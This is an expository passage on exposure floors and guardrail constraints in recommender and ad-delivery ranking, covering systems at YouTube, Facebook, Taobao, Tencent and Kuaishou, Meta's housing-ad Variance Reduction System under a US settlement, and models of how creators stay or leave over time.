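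Looking for more candidates without regard to groups can worsen unequal exposure. Jänich tested a search method that takes the best results so far and adds their nearest neighbours from a graph of similar documents. On Wikipedia articles, this made exposure less equal for all seven ways of grouping the articles with one re-ranker, and for six of the seven with another. Most of an article's neighbours belonged to its own group, so a first selection skewed towards certain groups brought in more articles from those groups.

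Jänich then tried six changes, such as linking articles to neighbours from other groups and setting group quotas. All six improved the distribution of exposure without compromising relevance. Rewriting queries with a language model, to find more documents from under-represented groups, also helped. A recommender usually has no query to rewrite, but it could add a retrieval source that searches only within an under-represented group, though it would then have to score the extra candidates.

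## Production systems that adjust weights to keep a metric above a floor

An operator can avoid some of these measurement errors by testing a ranking on real users. If small suppliers receive 9% of the clicks in a live test, the operator can count those clicks directly, without assuming any position weights. Facebook and YouTube have built systems that use such tests. Engineers set a floor for one metric, and software searches for ranking weights that keep the metric above it. Of the methods companies have described for ranking unpaid results, this one comes closest to letting an operator state a goal.

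### Searching for weights with live tests

In 2019 Facebook called the ranking formula for its News Feed a "value model". A team might want the weights in this formula that produce the most "meaningful interactions" without pushing other metrics below a set level. Testing every combination is impractical, because 13 weights with only three values each give 1.6 million combinations, and a single test can need millions of users.

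Bayesian optimisation gets by with far fewer tests. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, on the assumption that similar settings give similar results. For any untested setting, the model predicts each metric and how uncertain that prediction is. The next setting to test is the one with the highest value of

$$\text{expected improvement on the best setting so far} \times P(\text{every floor holds}).$$

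Suppose one setting has an expected improvement of 2% and a 30% chance of meeting the floors, while another has an expected improvement of 1% and a 90% chance. Multiplying each improvement by its probability gives scores of 0.6 and 0.9, so the method tests the second setting.

Random error in the tests complicates this, because nobody can be sure which earlier setting was best or which met the floors. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* by averaging over many plausible versions of the past results. They used the method to tune six retrieval settings in a Facebook ranking system, maximising one metric with a floor on another that tended to fall as the first rose. They tested 31 configurations spread across the possible range, then three that the method proposed. One of those three met the floor and beat the existing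 configuration and all 31 others.

In larger searches, with 10 to 20 weights, 20 live tests were too few to predict most metrics much better than guessing the average. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, added a simulator that replays recorded sessions under new weights and adds up the predicted clicks and comments. The simulator takes few resources to run but usually exaggerates the effects, probably because it can't account for people's limited time and attention. This makes it unsafe for checking a floor, because that check depends on a metric's actual level and not just on which setting does better. Their statistical model therefore learns from both sources at once and uses the live results to correct the simulated ones.

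In one search, Facebook tuned 13 weights subject to three metric floors. It began with 20 live tests and 100 simulated ones. Most of the 20 settings tested live broke a floor, and none of the others beat the existing hand-tuned weights. Facebook then ran two more rounds, each with 30 simulated tests and about ten live tests of the most promising settings. After 40 live tests in total, it had found clearly better weights that met all three floors. Four similar searches, with 10 to 20 weights and three to five floors, each took 40 to 50 live tests.

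A search like this finds weights that meet the floors at the time of the test. The weights then stay fixed, so the results drift away from the goal, as they did with C's hand-set boost. The floors also weren't always strict requirements. Letham and colleagues report that teams often preferred to pick the final setting by hand, based on how they judged the trade-offs.

### Updating weights as the model changes

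YouTube's engineers often had to search for new weights when they added a feature or changed a model's structure. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that adjusts the weights during training. YouTube first launched it on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed.

The system assumes that a user looks down a list and, at each video, clicks, leaves or moves on to the next. For each video it predicts the probabilities of clicking and leaving, $p_{\text{click}}$ and $p_{\text{leave}}$. It also predicts the lift $L$, which is how much more future reward follows from a click than from leaving. Leaving has some value of its own, because the user may come back later through the home page or a search. The score is

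$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}}\,\left(L_1 + w_2 L_2 + \dots + w_m L_m\right),$$

where $L_1$ is the lift in user satisfaction, the primary objective, and the other lifts belong to secondary objectives. If 10% of users click on a video and 10% leave on seeing it, the fraction is 0.5. If 5% click and only 1% leave, it is 0.83. With equal lifts, the second video goes first, since most users who skip it stay to see the next one.

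Much like Brantley's team, Wu and colleagues set a floor on the long-run total of each secondary reward. Their system can't observe those totals in time to adjust the weights, so it uses a substitute. On a small share of requests, it moves a random video to the top and records the immediate reward. For each secondary objective, it requires the correlation between that reward and the weighted sum of lifts to stay above a minimum. Among the weights that meet this requirement, it chooses those that change the primary score least. With a single constraint, this only requires solving a quadratic equation, so the system can update the weights continually.

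Before YouTube launched this constraint, a change to the model's architecture moved a secondary metric by 13.15%. After the launch, the same change moved it by 1.46%, which the team considers small for that metric. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't name the metric, but it is direct evidence that automatically adjusted weights can hold a trade-off steady when fixed weights don't.

The correlation is a poor way to state a goal, though, because it measures how closely the ranking follows a metric, not how much of the metric users get. Nobody could translate "half of the artists should be local" into a minimum correlation without trying it out. The engineers still had to tune the constraint settings with live experiments, but no longer after every change to the model.

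In another of their experiments, setting the value of leaving to zero raised satisfaction from the watch page's own recommendations by 0.2% but lowered the overall metric by 0.46%. A floor measured on one page could have the same problem, because the page could meet its target while the group loses exposure elsewhere on the site.

### Automated Constraint Targeting

A largely overlapping team at YouTube later replaced the correlation with an estimate of the metric itself. *ACT*, short for Automated Constraint Targeting, has four steps:

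1. On a small fraction of requests, YouTube picks two random candidates, shows them in prominent positions and records how users respond.
2. For any trial set of weights, the system rescores the stored pairs. The higher-scoring video in each pair is the winner, and the estimate is the metric's average over all winners. If the metric is likes, for example, the estimate is the fraction of winners that users liked.
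3. The system tries a grid of weights, keeps those whose estimates meet every guardrail, and chooses the smallest. Formally, it minimises $\sum_i w_i^2$ subject to $\hat S_i(w) \ge \varepsilon_i$ for each secondary metric $i$, where $\hat S_i$ is the estimate and $\varepsilon_i$ the guardrail.
4. It exports a ranking formula with those weights and repeats the whole process regularly, for instance every day.

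The random pairs matter because ordinary logs mostly contain videos that the current formula already ranks highly, and so provide little evidence of what a different formula would do.

Suppose the metric is the share of winners that come from small suppliers, and the sample has five pairs, each with one video from a small supplier and one from a large supplier. The small supplier's video scores 0.10 higher in the first pair and 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15 lower in the others. Without a boost, small suppliers win one pair in five. A guardrail of 60% requires three wins, so the smallest sufficient boost is just over 0.05. If retraining then adds 0.04 to the score of every large supplier's video, small suppliers win only the first pair with that boost. The next daily run raises the boost to just over 0.09, which brings small suppliers back to 60% with no change to the goal.

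In a live test, the engineers changed the production model in a way they knew would lower a secondary metric, described only as "a video property". The metric fell by 13.40% with a weight set by hand, but by only 2.25% with automatic weights. That drop is still nearly three times the 0.8% by which routine retraining typically moves the metric, so the automatic weights didn't fully protect it.

For a second metric, which concerns how the system ranks different formats, the change shrank from +0.39% to +0.03%. The plus sign is puzzling because the paper describes this modification, too, as lowering the metric. If the sign is right, the system removed a surplus. It can do this because it always searches for the smallest weights that keep the metric above its floor, so it lowers a weight until the surplus is gone or the weight reaches zero. A group that gained exposure from a new model could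 therefore lose that gain at the next run.

Across 100 earlier A/B tests, the offline estimate had a correlation of 0.82 with the measured change in the first metric, so it accounts for about two thirds of the variation in those changes. This is good for a method that uses two videos at a time, when real users see a whole list, but the unexplained third means that misses like the 2.25% can still occur.

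The search also gets harder with each added goal because the number of weight combinations grows exponentially. YouTube avoids this in production by tuning the weights one at a time. Its engineers justify this by the low correlation between their guardrail metrics. When they reversed the tuning order for two of the metrics, the first metric's weight came out the same. An operator with many supplier groups couldn't rely on this, because boosting one group takes exposure from the others.

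Unlike the controllers described earlier, the system doesn't track past shortfalls. It checks whether today's formula would meet the guardrail on recent data, so if a group got too little exposure last week, this week's weights don't make up for it. The system therefore maintains a rate of exposure but doesn't guarantee a total. An operator could add a running tally fairly easily. For example, if a group was due 10% of exposure over four weeks of equal traffic and got 8% in the first, the operator could raise the guardrail to about 10.7% for the other three.

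### Exposure thresholds at Taobao

YouTube doesn't say in its papers whether any guardrail concerns exposure for a group of creators. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, has been more open about such goals. In *Controllable Multi-Objective Re-ranking with Policy Hypernetworks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a re-ranker they built for Taobao, whose priorities staff can change while it is running, for example during a holiday sale. Changing an ordinary re-ranker's priorities requires retraining it, which takes hours or days. In the Taobao system, a small extra network takes the current weights for clicks, variety and other goals as input and generates the re-ranker's last few layers to match. The network learns this by training on randomly chosen weights.

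One of the goals is "flow control", a minimum share of exposure for a group such as new content. At first, Chen's team penalised every page on which the group's share was at or below a threshold. They judged this too strict, since they only wanted to control the share across all traffic, and so they made the penalty depend on the whole training batch:

$$-\,\mathbf{1}\left[\text{group's share of the batch} \le t\right] \times \left(\text{fraction of pages with a share} \le t\right).$$

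The first factor is 1 if the group's share of the batch is at or below the threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 20%, a batch with an average share of 21% incurs no penalty, even if half of the pages show nothing from the group. If the average share is 19%, every page of ten items with two or fewer from the group adds to the penalty. The penalty therefore works like a constraint on a total, applied to a batch of training pages instead of a month of requests.

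But the threshold is part of the training objective, and staff can later change only the weight on the penalty. They can increase the penalty for falling below 20%, but they have to retrain the system to raise the threshold to 25%. In a live test on the app's "Subscribe" page, moving each weight across its full range from 0 to 1 changed the corresponding metric by only 1.4% to 7%. A 7% increase would raise a group's share of exposure from 10% to 10.7%. One reason for the small effect is that the re-ranker picks ten items from only 20 candidates, so it can't help a group that the earlier stages left out.

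In a seven-day A/B test, the new re-ranker replaced a pipeline that staff had tuned by hand for years. New content's share of exposure rose by 4.27% in relative terms, and clicks per user rose by 0.62%. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the share reached its threshold. They also treat choosing the weights as a separate problem, and staff still set the weights by hand.

The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different exposure rule on Taobao's home page. There, language models infer what a shopper may want and suggest items, which compete with those from the existing recommender. The suggestions are more exploratory and may earn less, so Taobao wants to give them some exposure without losing too much revenue. If $x_i$ is the probability of showing suggestion $i$, and $s_i$ is its predicted revenue from clicks, the system should

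$$\text{maximise } \sum_i x_i s_i - \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i x_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q_{\min} \le \sum_i x_i \le Q_{\max},$$

with a further floor on revenue from purchases. The constant $\kappa$ spreads exposure over more items. The solution is

$$x_i = \frac{s_i + \alpha\,(o_i - \bar o) + r}{\kappa},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $o_i$ is the item's predicted revenue from purchases and $\bar o$ is the average over all suggestions. The multiplier $\alpha$ belongs to the revenue floor. The term $r$ is positive when total exposure would otherwise be too low and negative when it would be too high. Both are score boosts, like the multiplier that lifted C to 0.3.

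Computing this solution takes too long for production, so Taobao instead shows an item only if the fraction's numerator exceeds $\kappa$. Total exposure can therefore fall below the required minimum. Suppose three items have click revenues of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the revenue floor doesn't bind, $\kappa$ is 1 and the minimum total exposure is 2.1. The exact solution sets $r$ to 0.1 and shows the items with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 2.1. The simplified rule shows none of them, because no numerator exceeds 1. Staff could prevent this by choosing a higher $r$ or a lower $\kappa$, but those settings would then determine the exposure instead of the stated minimum.

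In a two-week test, the share of recommended items that were new to the user was 11.46% higher than with the previous version. But the new version also changed how the language models worked, so the test doesn't show how much of the increase came from the exposure rule.

Google has quantified exposure more directly. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployed system that divides a budget of impressions, as in advertising, among new items. The system divides this budget for the platform's long-term benefit, not to guarantee any item or supplier a particular amount.

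### Stating a floor in plain words

In 2026 several companies used language models to tune ranking weights. The system at the Chinese company Tencent looks much more like a goal interface. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a page that appears after a mobile payment and has up to four slots for 46 candidate items. A business team without engineers adjusts the items' weights, and made about 920 changes in 30 days. Team members can now type a question into the company's chat system, such as "CPM must not drop; what change maximizes revenue?" (CPM is revenue per thousand impressions.) The software replays the day's requests with different weights and returns several options with their estimated effects, and a person decides whether to apply one.

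In one case, the team adopted three of the recommended changes, and revenue moved in the predicted direction over the next 14 days. Ao and colleagues haven't published how closely the size of the change matched the prediction. The floor applies only to that day's search, so CPM could fall below it if conditions change the following week.

The same project found that the weights in use sometimes differed from the ones staff had entered. A separate system that limits how often items appear had reduced one item's effective weight to a 67th of its configured value. Seven items had weights that gave them almost no exposure. A team that sets weights can miss this for a long time, but with an exposure target it would see the shortfall as soon as it checked the count.

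At Kuaishou, a language-model agent designs changes to the ranking, runs them as A/B tests and uses the results to choose the next test. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, score each test by

$$\sum_{j} w_j\,\rho_j \Delta_j \;-\; \phi \sum_{k} w_k \max\left(0,\, -\rho_k \Delta_k\right),$$

where $j$ runs over the main metrics, $k$ over the guardrail metrics, and $\Delta$ is the measured change. The second sum is a hinge like the one in the violation cost, with the floor at zero change. The factor $\rho$, between 0 and 1, discounts results that are statistically uncertain. This makes sense for gains, but it also discounts harm. If a guardrail metric falls by 2% and the confidence is 0.2, the agent counts a fall of 0.4%. Slow goals such as keeping suppliers are hard to measure in a short test, so this rule would protect them least. In a live deployment, the agent raised one sales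 metric by 4.829%, and all the guardrail metrics rose too.

*AgenticRecTune* (2026) likewise uses agents to tune weights and diversity thresholds in live tests, and reports a 3.43% rise in a diversity metric along with higher engagement. Netflix's language-model ranker, *GenRec* (2026), instead weights each past engagement in training according to goals that include fair exposure for different types of content, but the paper does not specify a level of exposure.

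The system in *CLEAR* (2026) is closer to a true controller, although it works for users, not the operator. Users state interests in their own words, and a counter tracks how much exposure each interest has recently received. The system promotes an interest less when its count is high and looks for more matching items when the count falls. The count includes matching items that the ordinary recommender supplied by itself, so the system only has to supply the rest. An operator could keep the same kind of count for a group of suppliers.

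### Whose floors, and at what level

The published floors are mostly set at current levels. YouTube's live test compared the metrics with their levels under the production model, Kuaishou's agent penalises any decline from the present, and PermR's seven floors at Avito were the levels the existing ranking achieved. Such a floor protects a group that already has exposure but guarantees nothing for C, which starts with none. A floor can mathematically be set higher. An engineer could enter a level twice as high as today's, and *ACT* would search for weights to reach it.

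YouTube keeps secondary metrics from falling below their present level largely so that engineers can compare models fairly. If a new model raises satisfaction by 0.5% while a secondary metric falls by 3%, the engineers can't tell whether the model is better or has merely traded one metric for the other. YouTube therefore computes separate weights for each experimental version, so that all versions meet the same guardrails. The paper also mentions stable incentives for creators, but most of its argument concerns the speed and reliability of development. Companies thus have a commercial reason to build most of the system that a supplier guarantee would need.

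The floors also apply to averages over traffic, so a few large members of a group can still take all of its exposure. Engineers or business staff choose the floors, and outsiders seldom learn even which metrics have one. For example, the phrase "a video property" could mean that a video comes from a small creator or that it is shorter than a minute.

All the evidence for these systems comes from the companies that built them, which choose what to publish. Letham and Bakshy call their main example typical of their successful searches, but don't say how many searches failed. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes another system of agents for improving recommenders, suggests how strong the selection can be. It counts 1,586 completed evaluations, but its results with real users come from nine launch records, all for candidates that engineers had picked. It also warns that a system that keeps every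 change that seems to help will keep some that were only lucky, and the apparent progress can't be reproduced. The most useful evidence for a floor would be a record of how often, and by how much, the metric fell below it over several months, but neither of YouTube's papers includes one.

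## An exposure constraint imposed by a legal settlement

A published record of this kind exists for housing adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The target came from an agreement with a government, and an outside reviewer reported how many adverts met it.

In June 2022 the United States sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that its algorithms for choosing who sees housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. A federal court approved a settlement within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act. It also agreed to build a system that would make the audience that saw an advert more like the audience eligible to see it.

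### The terms as a constraint

An advertiser chooses who may see an advert, such as everyone within 15 miles of a city, and Meta's auction decides which of those people do see it. The settlement's targets concern the auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out how it measures the gap between the two audiences:

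$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|\,\text{eligible share}_g - \text{delivered share}_g\,\right|$$

A group's delivered share is its share of the advert's impressions, the times the advert appeared on somebody's screen. Its eligible share is its share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible people received in the last 30 days, so heavy users count for more. If women have an eligible share of 50% and a delivered share of 40%, the gap is 10%, and moving a tenth of the impressions from men to women would close it. (The settlement calls this number "variance", but it isn't the variance of statistics.)

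The terms fit the parts of a long-term constraint fairly well:

| Part | In the settlement |
|---|---|
| Groups | Users, by sex (two groups) and by estimated race (Black, Hispanic, White, other) |
| Metric | Each group's share of the advert's impressions |
| Target | A gap of at most 10%, with a second threshold at 5% |
| Horizon | The advert's lifetime |
| Permitted misses at 10% | 8.3% of adverts for sex, 19% for race, in each four-month reporting period |

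These limits apply to adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, and slightly looser ones apply to all adverts with at least 300. The Justice Department announced the limits in January 2023 and gave Meta until the end of that year to meet them in stages.

The settlement permits some misses instead of setting a violation cost. Every miss counts equally, regardless of the size of the advert or the gap, so a gap of 11% counts the same as a gap of 50%.

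For sex, the 10% threshold is a pair of bounds like those described earlier for a housing advert. If women's eligible share is 40%, their delivered share has to lie between 30% and 50%. Race needs fourteen bounds, one for each combination of some but not all of the four groups, because the gap equals the largest amount by which any such combination's delivered share exceeds its eligible share. Brantley and colleagues cite the settlement as an example of a constraint set by a regulator and describe it as requiring demographic parity for each housing advert, though its actual terms are much looser.

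### How Meta adjusts delivery

Meta's controller, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), makes an advert more or less likely to win the auction by multiplying the advertiser's bid by a factor. The auction also multiplies the bid by the predicted chance that the user will act on the advert, adds a quality score, and shows the advert with the highest total.

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes the loop. An advert first runs without adjustment for a fixed number of impressions. Meta then counts the viewers in each group, compares each group's share of viewers with its share of the eligible audience, and adjusts bids until the next count. If Meta counts every 15 impressions, it measures an advert with 15,000 impressions about 1,000 times but one with 150 impressions only ten times. Counting more often would help small adverts but would reveal more about individual viewers.

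The controller is cruder than FairCo or the stationary controller, whose boosts grow with the gap. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* that it receives only the direction of each group's gap, and that its increases and reductions have fixed sizes. In past auctions, the increase would have moved a housing advert to the top about 40% of the time, and the reduction would have moved it to the bottom about 85% of the time.

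VRS also never receives a user's sex or race. It receives a numerical summary of the user's past activity. A neural network trained in simulation uses this summary to predict whether showing the user the advert would narrow the gap. Training rewards the network for impressions that go to underserved groups, so it has to learn which patterns of activity are associated with each group. Meta concedes that the summaries probably correlate with demographics.

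To count viewers by race, Meta uses surnames, postcodes and census statistics to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group. It processes people in batches and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. For the compliance figures, it assigns a person to a group when the probability exceeds 50%. This is similar to treating each person's most likely label as correct, which backfired in some of Mehrotra and Vishnoi's tests.

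One network handles sex and another handles race, and each outputs a vote on whether to raise the bid. If the votes differ, the controller makes no adjustment. In a two-week live test of this version, the share of housing adverts with a gap above 10% fell by 54% for sex and 30% for race. A second version replaced "no adjustment" with a reduction in the bid, and the share fell by 76% and 54% respectively. If that replacement also applies when the votes differ, the second version raises a bid only when both votes are to raise it and lowers it in all other cases. It would then narrow gaps largely by withholding adverts.

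### The compliance record

The reviewer's fifth report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers May to August 2024. For adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, it gives these shares of adverts within each threshold:

| Threshold | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, gap of at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, gap of at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, gap of at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
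| Race, gap of at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met all four targets for the larger set of adverts with at least 300 impressions. The four earlier reports, going back to June 2023, found that it had complied too.

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and pays for its work. Guidehouse recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied for each advert, and its results matched Meta's to the decimal. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic, but this check would not have detected a wrong count of impressions.

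Guidehouse tested parts of the method on artificial data. It found that results depend on the 50% cut-off for race. It also found that the privacy noise can make some small adverts look more balanced than they are, because Meta replaces negative noisy counts with zero. It judged both the cut-off and the replacement with zero reasonable. Missing impressions and undersized samples could also distort the results, but by less than the margin by which Meta passed.

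In December 2025, the Justice Department's page for the case still listed no report after the fifth. If none has been published since, there are no public figures for the last 22 months of the settlement. The agreement published by the Justice Department (2022) binds Meta only during its term, and court oversight ran until 27 June 2026, so Meta has probably been free to switch VRS off since then.

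It is unclear whether Meta has done so. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) announced the system's launch on Meta's behalf, and later its extension to employment and credit adverts. The page was still online in July 2026 with no notice that the system had ended, but it was last updated in December 2023.

### An outside test

Imana's team tested VRS as ordinary advertisers. They ran each advert twice, once labelled as housing, which switches VRS on, and once without the label. Meta doesn't allow unlabelled housing adverts, so the six adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The team tested each advert for sex and for race on three separate audiences, which gave 36 pairs of runs.

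Every audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so for the race tests the team took Black voters from some media regions and White voters from others, then inferred race from the region where the advert appeared. Each advert had a $20 budget for 24 hours and got about 1,500 impressions.

VRS narrowed the gaps. For race, all 18 adverts had a gap above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. For sex, 15 of the 18 were already under 5% without it. The researchers couldn't see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of the VRS adverts themselves, which is somewhat circular. But Meta could match almost the same share of voters in each group to an account, so the finding looks sound.

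With VRS on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.0%. The rise in cost mostly follows from the fall in reach, because reaching a tenth fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

Imana and colleagues treat VRS as the only difference between the two versions of an advert, but Meta says it also removes sensitive inputs, such as reported sex and age, from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit adverts. So the label may also have made the predictions less accurate, which could account for some of the lost reach. The two versions also ran on different audiences, to stop them competing with each other, so they faced different rivals in the auction.

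The team also labelled the hair advert as an employment advert and as a credit advert, categories in which Meta uses VRS voluntarily. With the housing label, 43–44% of viewers were Black, close to the estimated eligible share of 42%. With the other two labels, 55–60% were Black, not far below the 60–65% with no label, and the gap from the eligible share stayed above 10%. Meta has published no targets for employment or credit adverts, so the result suggests that the legally binding housing target mattered, though the team tested only one advert on three audiences.

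### Counting impressions and adverts

Suppose an advert for a flat appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the gap is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman have seen the advert. The argument is arithmetically correct, but Imana's team haven't shown that VRS behaves like this, only that the settlement would allow it.

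The settlement counts adverts, so one with a thousand impressions matters as much as one with a million. The researchers had no data on the size of housing adverts, so they used about 33,000 political ones instead. In that data, if Meta exempted the largest 19% of adverts, the most that the 10% race target allows, 79% of all impressions would be exempt, compared with 19% if it chose the adverts at random.

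The compliance figures give some reason to doubt that Meta does this. Adverts with more than 1,000 impressions meet the thresholds more often than a larger set that also includes adverts with fewer impressions, and Meta expected VRS to work better on large adverts because it has more chances to correct them. However, the published figures don't distinguish adverts with 2,000 impressions from those with two million.

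Another loophole is that an advert can show no gap by sex or race even though no Black woman sees it, if half of its viewers are Black men and the other half are White women. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, criticises VRS for ignoring such combinations of groups and for leaving out disability and national origin.

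### Levelling down, and who bears the cost

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off while nobody gains. For example, take an advert with 700 impressions among men and 300 among women, where the eligible shares are equal. The gap is 20%, and Meta could bring it within the 10% threshold in several ways:

| Change | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Move 100 impressions from men to women | 600 | 400 |
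| Add 167 impressions for women | 700 | 467 |
| Withhold 250 impressions from men | 450 | 300 |

The settlement treats all three as equally good, although the last does nothing for women.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. In four of the six paired tests of the hair advert, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially without a matching gain for the other. Six small tests of one advert can't show how common this is. The researchers also later corrected an error in the figures for men, though they say their conclusions stand.

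Meta says that multipliers don't necessarily change what an advertiser pays, since the price also depends on the competing adverts. That can be true when the advert would have won the auction anyway. But raising a bid changes the audience only when the advert wins an auction it would otherwise have lost, and those impressions are likely to cost more. Lowering a bid gives up impressions the advert could have had cheaply. The measured rise in cost is therefore plausible, even if part of it has another cause, and it means that the landlord reaches fewer people for the same $20.

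The settlement does not require this division of the cost. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could change how it prices these adverts and absorb part of the cost.

As an alternative to VRS, they also split the $20 equally between four campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Each group's reach was higher than under VRS in the great majority of 36 comparisons. Housing advertisers can't do this themselves, because Meta bars them from targeting by sex, but Meta could do it for them. An equal split of money doesn't guarantee equal impressions. The comparison also counted people reached, even though the adverts were set to maximise clicks. It therefore shows that VRS isn't the cheapest way to reach a balanced audience, but not that splitting the budget serves advertisers better overall.

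### Writing more of the purpose into the constraint

The settlement was precise enough for a reviewer to check Meta's compliance to a tenth of a percentage point, and Meta complied. The settlement was meant to ensure fair access to housing, but its constraint covered only the proportions in which impressions were distributed. Optimisation can worsen any outcome that neither the constraint nor the objective covers.

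Several of the gaps are easy to close in principle. To count people rather than impressions, the system can credit an impression only the first time a user sees the advert. The count is still a sum over requests, as a long-term constraint requires, but the system has to record which users have seen each advert. To stop large adverts from escaping the constraint, a regulator can set separate targets for small and large adverts, as Imana's team recommend.

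Preventing levelling down requires a second constraint, such as a rule that no group's reach may fall below what it would have been without VRS. Meta can't observe that level for an advert that runs with VRS, so it would have to run a random sample of adverts without it, as the researchers did. This would leave some housing adverts uncorrected. The rule also fits poorly with Ebadolahi's request for goals that don't depend on earlier delivery, because the old system's results would define the floor. A minimum number of people reached per dollar in each group would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose the number.

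The choice of baseline is harder to fix. Meta points out that eligible people may differ in how much an advert interests them, and asks whether a fair system should ignore this. Ebadolahi would rather have platforms ask users what they want to see than infer it from their behaviour. Meta also notes that an impression is not the same as the opportunity it advertises, and that platforms may not know which adverts improve people's lives. Neither Guidehouse nor Imana's team measured whether VRS helped anyone find a home.

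## Choosing targets by their long-run effects

A controller can hold a group at 10% of exposure for years without showing whether 10% is a sensible target. That depends on the effects of exposure over months, such as whether it keeps creators on the platform and whether users come back for their work. De Pasquale and colleagues give a small example of this problem.

### Three creators and 210 users

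A platform recommends one creator to each user in every round. The users fall into three groups, which find the creators relevant to different degrees:

| User group | Users | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Creators tend to leave if their share of all recommendations, $E_i$, falls below 10%. The probability that creator $i$ stays is

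$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100\,(E_i-0.10)}},$$

which is 99% for a share of 15%, 50% for a share of 10%, and under 1% for a share of 5%.

Ranking by relevance gives every user a utility of 0.9, for a total of 189. Creator 1 gets 200 of the 210 recommendations, creator 2 gets 10 (4.8%) and creator 3 gets none, so creators 2 and 3 almost certainly leave. Creator 1 is then the best option left for group 3, whose utility per user drops from 0.9 to 0.2. The other groups' utility doesn't change, so the total falls by less than 4%, to 182.

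The obvious remedy is to guarantee every creator a minimum share of exposure. If the minimum is 15%, each creator needs 31.5 recommendations per round. Creator 2 already has group 3 and takes the other 21.5 from group 2, at a loss of 0.5 each. Creator 3 takes 31.5 from the two large groups, whose users lose 0.9 each because they have no interest in creator 3. The total drops to 150, and almost three quarters of the loss comes from promoting creator 3.

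An opportunity floor avoids most of that loss. It sets each creator's minimum in proportion to total relevance, which is 182 for creator 1, 59 for creator 2 and 1 for creator 3. A floor of 0.534 recommendations per unit of relevance gives creator 2 the same 31.5 recommendations, but creator 3 only about half a recommendation. The total is 178. Creator 3 leaves, but very few users lose out as a result.

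The opportunity floor does worse when creator 3 is worth keeping despite low relevance today. This creator may be the only one with a certain viewpoint, or may develop their skills if given an audience. Even the highest opportunity floor that all three creators can meet at once, 0.87, would give creator 3 less than one recommendation in 210. An operator who wants to keep creator 3 for these reasons needs an exposure floor.

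De Pasquale and colleagues stress how much group 3 gains from these floors, but the effect on total utility is less favourable. Creator 2 will always need the extra exposure to stay, so total utility remains at 178, compared with 182 if the operator lets creator 2 leave. If exactly 10% of exposure were certain to keep creator 2, only 11 users would have to switch, and the total would be 183.5. If creator 2 needed 12%, the total would be 181.4. Keeping creator 2 therefore raises total utility only if this creator needs less than about 11.4% of exposure, and an operator is unlikely to know a creator's needs that precisely. The better argument for the floor is that without it, ten people would lose most of what they come for.

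### Deciding which suppliers to keep

A floor for every creator commits the operator to creator 3 as well. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, let the optimiser decide whom to keep. Each provider $c$ needs at least $\nu_c$ users per period and leaves for good if it gets fewer. If there are $n_q$ requests of type $q$, and a share $\pi_{qc}$ of them goes to provider $c$, the problem in its simplest form is to

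$$\text{maximise } \sum_{q,c} n_q\, \pi_{qc}\, r_{qc} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c \pi_{qc} = 1, \quad 0 \le \pi_{qc} \le y_c, \quad \sum_q n_q\, \pi_{qc} \ge \nu_c\, y_c.$$

Setting the binary switch $y_c$ to 1 gives the provider at least the users it needs, and setting it to 0 gives it none. With the three creators, the best solution keeps creators 1 and 2 at a threshold of 10%, but only creator 1 at 12%.

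Mladenov and colleagues also give an example in which providers depend on one another. Six users choose among three providers, each of which needs two users per round. If every user gets the best match, the providers have three, two and one users, and total utility is 10.2, taking a small quantity the paper leaves unspecified to be 0.1. Provider 3 then leaves because it has too few users. Its only user's utility drops from 2 to 0, and total utility falls permanently to 8.2.

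Boosting provider 3 alone doesn't solve this, because the user who minds switching least comes from provider 2, which would then be one user short and leave. The best plan moves one user from provider 1 to provider 2 and another from provider 2 to provider 3. Each of these users loses 0.2, all three providers survive, and the total stays at 9.8. An operator that set exposure targets for one provider at a time could easily miss this plan.

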